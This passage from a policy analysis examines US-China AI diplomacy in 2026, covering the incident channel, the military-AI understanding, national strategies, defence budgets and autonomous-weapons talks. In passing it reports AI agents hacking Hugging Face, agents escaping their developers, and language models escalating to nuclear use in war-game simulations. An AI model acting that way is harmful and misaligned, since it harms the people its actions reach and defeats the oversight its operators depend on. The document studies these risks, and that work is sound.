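On 20 September, four days before Xi came to the White House, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had long wanted to revisit. China's trade negotiator called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal.

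It had accepted by the end of the summit. On 26 September both governments confirmed that they would establish a dialogue and an incident channel. The United States did so in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China did so in one item of an official list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

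| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or "SI" | AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Agreement on the name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | None listed |

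Apart from the names, the two versions are so similar that negotiators probably settled the wording together. The White House announced that Xi had accepted Trump's term, but two days later Guo told reporters that China was ready to continue through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Either Xi agreed to the term and his government ignored it, or the White House overstated what he had said. The disagreement over the name is minor, but it bears on how far to trust one government's account of what both leaders agreed.

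Both versions cover the same technology for now. But if Washington later defines "Super Intelligence" more narrowly, Beijing might count an accident with an ordinary AI model as an incident when Washington would not.

American officials have talked about a much more ambitious agenda than the published agreement contains. According to The Express Tribune, Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested that future talks could produce protocols for dealing with AI agents nobody can control, and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These are the two stronger fears behind the forecast, loss of control and proliferation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he added that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. These are American hopes for the dialogue, and the Chinese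 list includes no such protocols or tests. It also sets no limit on what either country may build or release, and does not define a frontier model.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. That seems fair, since officials who already know each other and how to get in touch can act faster in an emergency, even if the agreement that introduced them is vague.

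### What the incident channel leaves open

Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's original proposal required an incident to be a national security event, but both published versions refer simply to incidents.

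Three cases from 2026 show how much depends on the definition. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. No Chinese organisation is known to have been harmed, so Washington could reasonably have treated the hack as a matter for the companies. But Beijing would have wanted to be told, because similar agents might reach Chinese networks next time.

In another case that summer, the Americans linked a hack to China. The Trump administration responded by pressing Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models worldwide, the Washington Examiner reports. Alerting Beijing would have warned a possible culprit and revealed what American investigators knew.

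The hacker who attacked the South Korean banks mainly used a Chinese model. The victims were outside China and the United States, and the agreement does not require either government to warn anyone else.

Neither government has said who will staff the channel. The treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade negotiated it, but neither man's department is an obvious contact if an AI agent is hacking into a power station at night. There is also a military line. At the September summit, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI-guided naval drone malfunctioned and hit a Chinese ship, officers might use the military line while civilians used the AI channel, and the two groups might give different explanations.

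Older agreements were more precise about notification. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range missiles, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. Governments can't give advance notice of AI accidents, but they could specify how soon after discovering one they must report it and what the report must include.

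A channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese defence ministry refused the call.

A government may not believe even a prompt alert. Bessent says the dialogue is partly meant to prevent misunderstandings, and the most dangerous one would be mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI attack on its power grid is deliberate. If Washington would send the same message either way, the alert gives Beijing no reason to change that estimate.

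If Washington reported every accident but sent a false alert after only half of its deliberate attacks, an alert would lower the chance that the attack was deliberate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. That would help, but it would make the absence of an alert more dangerous, because on these assumptions any attack without one must have been deliberate. In reality, the American company responsible might not have noticed yet that its agent had escaped.

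Governments could make alerts easier to believe by sharing records of what the AI did, much as Delangue asked companies to do at the Security Council. Such records might expose how a valuable model works or what a spy agency was using it for. The channel will therefore be most useful in cases that embarrass neither government very much, unless they agree beforehand on what to share.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

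Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview, in which his wording shifts.

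He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. These are different rules. If a general ordered an attack by a thousand drones that then chose their own targets, it would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but break the first, because choosing a target is also a military decision.

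"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control." Biden and Xi had spoken of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which means that a person decides. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent's wording covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement did, but it may require much less human judgment.

The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention the understanding. The fuller one, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), from the state news agency Xinhua (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. Xinhua's English version on the Chinese government's website, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has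 the same sentence about human control. Neither version mentions military decisions.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for the understanding is therefore the account of one American official, Bessent, in a television interview. He is probably describing something that was said, since he had just come back from the meeting and Xi's public remarks point in the same direction. But the confusion over "super intelligence" in September is a reason for caution. In 2024 the Chinese government included the nuclear statement in its own summary, and it could have done the same here if it wanted the world to regard the understanding as a commitment.

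In the Chinese-language account, Trump wants more cooperation on farm goods, energy and 超级智能, the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence, while Xi uses the word for AI. A Chinese reader who had not heard of Trump's new name for AI might conclude that he had offered to build superintelligence with China. The English version omits Trump's remark.

Bessent had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's accounts nor AsiaOne's report of his interview mentions the exchange that both governments had scheduled for November. Officials may have held it quietly at a lower level. The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, which could eventually give the dialogue a timetable.

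### Human control without global rules

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for AI safeguards at the September summit with Trump's resistance to curbs. Trump, who had rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly a few days earlier, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue with China but repeated his warning about global governance. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington had also asked the G20 to refrain from governing AI. China, by contrast, wants international governance, and Guo called for the UN to have a central role at the same press briefing where he welcomed the dialogue.

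Despite their different positions, Trump and Xi could both agree to the dialogue and the incident channel because these involve only their two governments. No international body would judge American companies, and Xi could keep making his case for the UN. Xi probably also welcomed having China treated as one of two AI powers.

Xi's position sounds more cautious, but he has said very little about what human control would require. If it meant that developers must be able to stop their own models, Chinese companies' open-weight releases would not meet the requirement. China also has an interest in calling for restraint because it is some months behind, and any slowdown would give it time to catch up.

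This is roughly the reverse of the game Roussel and colleagues analysed, in which a state with a large lead does best to pause and the state behind does best to race. One explanation is that the American lead is too small for Washington to feel safe. Another is that public statements are a poor guide to what the two countries are doing. For example, China can call for human control while its companies train new models as fast as their chips allow.

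### Where AI stood among the other subjects

Asia Times reported in July that frontier AI and intellectual property were expected to top the agenda in September. By the time Xi arrived, both presidents had higher priorities. Trump wanted Chinese help with Iran and Xi wanted an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). The article lists AI safeguards alongside trade and the war in Iran.

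AI is seventh on the Chinese list of eight outcomes, after Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on international waterways, the wartime alliance between the two countries, tariffs and the drug trade, and before the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The order is weak evidence of China's priorities, because Xinhua's Chinese and English accounts of the Shenzhen meeting order the subjects differently. The Chinese account lists Taiwan before trade, and puts AI last among the specific subjects Xi raised, while the English account puts AI before Taiwan.

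How precise the promises are is a better guide. The trade arrangements contain amounts, deadlines and complaints about missed targets:

- The two countries plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods.
- In September they extended their tariff truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.
- Bessent said that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but had fallen behind on another $17 billion of farm goods, as *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports.
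- American officials also complained that deliveries of rare earths were falling short.

The only date set in the AI agreement between the United States and China is for the next exchange of views. The agreement requires almost nothing of either country, so neither can accuse the other of breaking it.

In his opening remarks in Shenzhen, Trump talked about the Board of Trade, American farmers, keeping energy flowing through the Strait of Hormuz and stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The meeting lasted an hour. If interpretation took up half of it and the presidents divided the rest equally among eight subjects, AI would have got less than four minutes. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin called for fewer nuclear weapons at a separate summit on nuclear arms.

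AI's low position may partly reflect how difficult it is to make progress on. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chips, and that governments may prefer to start there to build trust. Even so, AI came up at all three meetings in 2026, while the Biden administration's talks had lapsed after one. The two presidents now discuss AI regularly, which counts towards the test of attention, but they have not treated it as urgent.

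### Did either side give anything up?

The test of priority is whether a state has sacrificed another interest for an agreement on AI. Loosening its chip controls is the most obvious concession Washington could offer, but it refused to discuss them in September. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that limits Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

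Experts disagree about whether Washington should make such a trade. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider loosening export controls in return for an AI safety pact. Triolo argues in the same article that publicly accusing China of relying on theft and loopholes will make technical talks about safety harder. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to leave chips out of the talks avoids that dispute. But a dialogue that leaves out chips, open-source policy and access to models can hardly produce a major concession, because those are the things the two sides would have to give up.

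The chips China can already buy would not be worth much in a bargain. Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. Washington would probably have to offer more advanced chips to get something valuable in return, and those would do more to help China catch up.

China does not seem to have given up anything either. It could have offered to hold back dangerous open-weight models, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 between the May and September summits, after a delay that the company announced on its own initiative. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If Xi had agreed to restrict those models, Bessent would surely have mentioned it.

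China arguably made a small sacrifice by talking at all. It had wanted chip controls on the agenda but accepted a dialogue without them. In the week when Washington tightened those controls, China still went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting and repeated its call for cooperation on AI safety. In July 2024, by contrast, it had suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Its restraint in 2026 could mean that it values the AI dialogue for its own sake. But Xi was hosting a major summit and had tariff cuts and a trade truce to protect, so AI may have had little to do with that restraint.

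So far, the agreement shows that both governments take AI seriously enough to talk, but not that either would give anything up for the sake of restraint. The channel could still come to require that. If the two governments defined what counts as an incident and began to share records of real accidents, they would be giving up some secrecy, which neither does lightly.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. The tariff cuts are still not final and the truce expires less than a month after the summit, whereas the AI dialogue has no comparable deadline.

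## How governments treat AI in their security strategies and armed forces

A government's own strategies and budgets reveal more about its priorities than its agreements with rivals, which include only what both sides will accept. Officials have to rank dangers in a strategy and fund their choices in a budget. American documents from late 2025 and 2026 treat AI mainly as something to win with. European and Chinese officials write more about AI's dangers, but mostly outside the documents that guide their armed forces.

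### Where AI ranks in American strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is deliberately selective, on the principle that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". It names five core interests abroad. Four concern the Western Hemisphere, trade and shipping in Asia, Europe, and the Middle East. The fifth is that American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing should lead the world. The strategy also lists AI among the fields that will decide future military power, and as a product that helped win over the Gulf states. It doesn't warn that AI could reach terrorists or escape human control. Given how selective the strategy is, that omission was probably deliberate, though the document predates the hacking models of 2026.

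The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* in January 2026. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* lists the strategy's four priorities in order: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more, and rebuilding the arms industry. The strategy discusses AI under the last priority, as a technology that could help factories produce weapons. The department also wants more contact with China's armed forces to prevent clashes, and those talks could eventually cover rules for military AI.

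American intelligence agencies give AI more space. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026) has a section on AI, calls it a defining technology of the century and warns that humans must keep control of the machines. But AI is not among the agencies' top concerns for the homeland, which are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, rivalry between major powers and weapons of mass destruction.

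The assessment mainly covers the year ahead, so it would tend to leave out a danger that officials expected in 2029. In the section on hacking, the agencies blame China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs but do not mention AI. They finished the assessment in mid-March, shortly before Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, so the next one will be a good test of whether AI-assisted hacking has changed their view.

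Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three years of US intelligence threat assessments. AI has become more prominent in them since 2024, but some of the misuses that worried officials then are no longer mentioned. The 2024 edition discussed propaganda, surveillance and the possibility of new chemical weapons. The 2026 edition barely mentions disinformation, probably for political reasons, since the administration and its party had spent two years dismantling efforts against it.

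Trump's clearest instructions are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed in June. He promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models without delay. The AI they adopt must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary. American policy therefore addresses the fear of losing control of AI, but as a quality standard for equipment rather than a subject for diplomacy.

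The memorandum also includes a measure to limit the spread of AI. It gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. These partnerships could include help with vetting employees, sharing intelligence about threats and making data centres more secure. This is a kind of nonproliferation, but it is voluntary and meant mainly to keep an American lead.

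Trump's memorandum replaced one that Joe Biden had signed in October 2024. Sullivan (2024) presented Biden's version in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* as a strategy for harnessing AI's power and managing its risks. Biden's accompanying framework required agencies to keep humans involved in decisions critical to using nuclear weapons. Trump also rescinded the guidance associated with Biden's memorandum, but according to Bessent, he has since agreed with Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions.

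### What other governments have written

In its October 2025 recommendations for China's fifteenth five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party's Central Committee called for spreading AI through every industry and seizing the "commanding heights" of its use. It also counted AI among the newer fields of national security, along with data, biology and space.

The sharper Chinese warnings come from a technical committee that works with the internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) warns that AI could make knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and makes preventing loss of control over AI a guiding principle. Both of the stronger fears behind the forecast therefore appear in an official Chinese document. But the framework is only guidance, and it did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

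The European Union (EU) addresses military AI and the risks from AI in separate documents. Its March 2025 white paper on defence lists seven areas where members need more military capability, one of which covers AI, quantum computing, cyber and electronic warfare. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, these risks include loss of control over AI and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Companies that break the Act can be fined, so the EU has gone further than the United States or China in imposing legal duties to address these risks.

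Britain's national security strategy of June 2025 calls for more "sovereign" capabilities in technologies such as AI, meaning capabilities that do not depend on foreign suppliers. India has never published a national security strategy. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks but rely mostly on existing law and voluntary measures. Russia's national security strategy, last revised in 2021, treats AI as a technology to develop and as a tool for protecting information systems.

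| Government | Where AI stands in its main documents | Proliferation or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, security strategy | In the last of five core interests, as a source of advantage | Neither |
| United States, defence strategy | An aid to arms production; not one of four priorities | Neither is a priority |
| United States, threat assessment | Has its own section, but is not a top homeland concern | A brief warning to keep human control |
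| China | A priority for industry and a newer field of national security | Both, in non-binding guidance |
| EU | Part of one of seven military capability areas | Both, in the rules for civilian AI |
| Britain | A capability the country should have at home | Both, in the work of its AI Security Institute |
| India | A means of development; no published security strategy | Loss of control, in guidelines |
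| Russia | A technology to develop and a tool for information security | Neither is prominent |

The comparison is limited because the documents differ in purpose and date, and a defence strategy is unlikely to discuss runaway AI research. Still, none of these governments organises its security policy around either fear, the way many governments did around terrorism after 2001.

### Where the American money would go

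The Pentagon has asked for much more money for AI and drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion for what it calls next-generation technology and autonomy, which would be about 7% of a total defence budget of $1.45 trillion.

| Purpose | Request (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| AI computing | 46.0 |
| Buying unmanned aircraft, vessels and vehicles | 16.9 |
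| Defending bases and other sites against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces in wartime | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
| Training and organising the people who use them | 4.3 |
| Secret work on "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 |
| Other AI projects | 0.5 |

Less than half of the request is for the kind of AI that matters most to the forecast. Many drones need little AI, and the largest items under drones are for hardware, supply and defence. But the $46 billion for computing is almost as much as the $47 billion requested for munitions in the same document. Half of that $46 billion would buy about 770,000 chips at $30,000 each, several times as many as a frontier training run needs.

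The Pentagon wants some of this computing for a "strategic training core", so it may intend to train large models of its own. This is the part of the published request that most resembles a government project to build superintelligence, but it is still very different from one. The stated reasons are to replace scattered groups of chips and get better value for money, and Trump told the armed forces in his memorandum to prefer commercial or open-source models.

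Spending on drones would rise even more steeply. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, would grow about 240-fold in a year, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Only $1 billion of that is in the ordinary budget. The rest is "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to approve in a separate bill.

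By August 2026 Congress had shown little hurry to approve the AI and drone money. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that three of the four congressional defence committees had released their versions of the ordinary budget, but none had dealt with the $350 billion package that contains this money. Members were discussing a smaller package. If Congress approved only the ordinary budget, the drone group would get more than four times its previous funding, but only 2% of what it requested.

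The request is therefore good evidence of what the administration wants but weak evidence of what the United States will spend. The Pentagon does seem willing to give up other things. It also proposed to cut or end funding for an early-warning aircraft and for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. But these cuts would free up money for many purposes, and none of them limits AI or requires anything of a foreign government.

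### What safety offices get by comparison

Britain opened the first government institute for AI safety in November 2023, building on a task force that had £100 million in funding. The United States, Japan, Singapore and others followed, and a year later nine countries and the EU formed an international network. The institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and study how to keep AI under control.

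In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names suit governments that worry more about foreign attackers than about losing control of AI, though the British institute still studies that risk. China has no single equivalent, but in 2025 a group of its universities and research institutes formed an association to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes.

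The American institute began with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. The Pentagon has requested about $46 billion for AI computing, which would be 460 times the institute's budget even if that budget had since grown tenfold. The ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, since testing a model costs far less than building a data centre. But no institute has the power to stop a company from releasing a model, and a larger budget would not give it that power.

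The United States and Russia treat AI chiefly as a source of advantage, judging by what they fund and enforce. The United States promises dominance in its strategies, and its requested spending closely matches that promise. China also puts advantage first, though it doesn't publish its military spending on AI. Its warnings about dangerous knowledge are hard to reconcile with its companies' open-weight releases. India's main programme provides computing to its own researchers and companies, which is consistent with treating AI as a means of development.

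The EU and Britain come closer to treating AI as a danger as well. The EU does so through law, but it spends mostly on catching up. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Britain has the strongest AI testing institute relative to its size, but its 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a digital network that would use AI to connect sensors with weapons.

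### Why middle powers want AI of their own

Countries that don't have frontier AI developers have started expensive programmes to depend less on countries that do. In 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for computing, models and training, and Canada promised C$2 billion for computing. In October 2025 Nvidia said that South Korea's government and companies would get more than 260,000 of its chips. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses with American partners.

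A government may want domestic AI because it wants models that work well in its country's languages, or because it doesn't want a foreign company to hold its hospital records. Governments also hope to keep some of the profits. Their main strategic fear is that someone else could cut off a service that government offices, banks and armed forces have come to rely on.

The US government gave them grounds for this fear in 2026. It temporarily blocked exports of Claude Mythos and pressed Anthropic to disable two other Claude models worldwide after a suspected Chinese hack. In November it began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to several friendly countries. Each decision had a plausible security reason, but a foreign hospital or bank that relied on one of these products would have had no say in it.

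American strategy documents offer little reassurance. In its section on the Western Hemisphere, the 2025 security strategy demands "sole-source contracts for our companies" from the countries over which the United States has most leverage. It also suggests that countries that align their export controls with American ones might get better access to technology. This would be the kind of bargain the forecast predicts, but its aim is to keep technology from rivals, whether or not the technology itself is dangerous.

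The US government has the same fear about its own suppliers. Trump's memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially change it without official approval. Governments that rent AI from American companies have much more reason to worry than the US, which has the most powerful AI industry in the world.

National programmes only partly solve the problem, because most of them run on Nvidia chips. A country that owns its data centre can keep using the chips it has, but it needs American permission to buy the next generation. Chinese open-weight models are another option, though their users may come to depend on China for improvements.

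These programmes are mixed evidence for the forecast. They make AI in general a larger part of foreign policy, because governments have to negotiate for chips, electricity and access to models. But they also give more governments a stake in the spread of AI. A country that has just spent billions on its own model will be harder to persuade that only a few states should have the best ones.

### AI in current wars

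American intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 assessment that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, which they called a significant shift in modern warfare. They also wrote that the spread of remotely operated and autonomous weapons in Ukraine had forced both sides to invent new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Some drones there can follow a target by themselves over the last part of their flight, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them.

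The best-known case of AI in targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system named Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person was involved in each decision but had little time to judge the target.

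The CIA is also using AI in the work that precedes such decisions. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. An AI error in a report could then influence a president's decision even if humans still operated every weapon.

Experiments give some reason to worry about this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models led rival countries in a simulation. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. The simulations are crude, and no government is known to let a language model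 make such decisions. The results are more relevant to language models used as advisers, because a tired officer might accept their suggestions.

All of this is closer to commanders gradually handing over their judgement to AI systems than to losing control in the strong sense, since they can still switch the systems off. This handover could happen without any breakthrough in AI, because the side that decides faster has an advantage.

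### Votes and rules on autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may do so when a weapon is designed or launched, and need not approve every target. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate warning that the armed forces are combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

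Some members of Congress want closer supervision of AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's intelligence bill (2026) includes sections on reviewing how agencies use AI to support targeting, labelling AI's contributions clearly, and studying whether AI could cause accidental escalation. The House Armed Services Committee paired a section on updating the policy for autonomous systems with one on deploying AI models rapidly. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Hegseth, 2026) also emphasizes speed and aims to remove bureaucratic barriers.

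International talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014, mostly in Geneva under a convention on inhumane weapons. That forum works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, but these are not binding.

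In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. In December 2024 the full Assembly passed another resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it.

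The majority was still large in November 2025, when the committee voted 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, but the United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting no. Several of the leading makers and users of military drones oppose or abstain, so the size of the majority is poor evidence of whether a treaty would restrain them.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has sought only voluntary principles. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A year later in Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support among the most important countries has shrunk as their armed forces have used AI more.

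Suspicion is one reason, and the technical difficulty of verification is another. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, recall how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do, or whether a drone will still wait for a human command after inspectors leave.

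Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from AI in national security. They suggest confidence-building measures instead, such as greater openness about military research. Governments would give up less by adopting these measures than by limiting weapons, but they could also easily abandon them, as the falling number of signatures at the summits suggests.

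### American rules that could reach abroad

On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

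The accord could affect diplomacy even though it does not commit any foreign government. Allies might ask the same companies for the same audits, which would spread a common standard without a treaty. Better internal controls could also help the incident channel with China, because Washington can report an accident only after the company responsible has noticed it. If Bessent wants to compare tests of advanced models with Beijing, he will need American tests. Much of this depends on whether the January standards are specific enough for an auditor to find that a company has failed them, and on what happens to a company that fails.

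Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the far more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and Trump, who resists even modest guardrails, would be very unlikely to sign it.

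In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It would be easier to defend because it would leave existing products alone, but AI already does much of the leading companies' research, which would make the ban harder to define. Even if it passed, it would not meet the test for the strongest claim unless the US government used it to seek similar limits in other countries. Its supporters would have good reason to try, since a ban on American companies alone would leave Chinese companies free to overtake them.

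## Whether a few years is the right time frame

The forecast runs only until about 2030, but it does not require a treaty banning recursive self-improvement worldwide, the kind of agreement that governments have usually taken decades to reach. The timing therefore depends mostly on how long governments take to decide that a new danger justifies real sacrifices.

### How long earlier dangers took

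Nuclear weapons became a central issue in world politics almost at once. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the American, British and Canadian leaders warned that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, and asked for a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, starting with the uranium mines. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests two months later. The treaty against the spread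 of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

Officials recognised the danger of computer attacks early, but leaders were slow to raise it with each other. In 1983 Ronald Reagan asked his top general whether the plot of *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer, could really happen, and in 1984 he signed a directive on the security of government computers. No American president made hacking a main subject of talks with his Chinese counterpart until 2013. That June, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin also agreed on a direct line for cyber emergencies. A treaty against cybercrime has existed since 2001, but no treaty specifically limits how states may hack one another.

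Leaders were even slower to respond to climate change. Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers warned him in 1965 that carbon dioxide could noticeably change the climate by 2000. Leaders took up the subject in earnest in 1988, when the UN set up its climate panel. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and agreed to the first binding emissions cuts in 1997, though the United States never ratified the 1997 agreement.

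For AI, a reasonable starting point is September 2021, when the British government said in its national AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk from AGI that does not share human aims. Leaders took notice two years later. Bremmer wrote in *The AI power paradox* (August 2023) that no head of state he met a year earlier had asked about AI, but that it now came up in every meeting.

| Danger | First official warning | Leaders take it up | Direct line between rivals | Major binding agreement | Years from warning to agreement |
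|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1963 | 1963 (tests), 1968 (spread) | 18, 23 |
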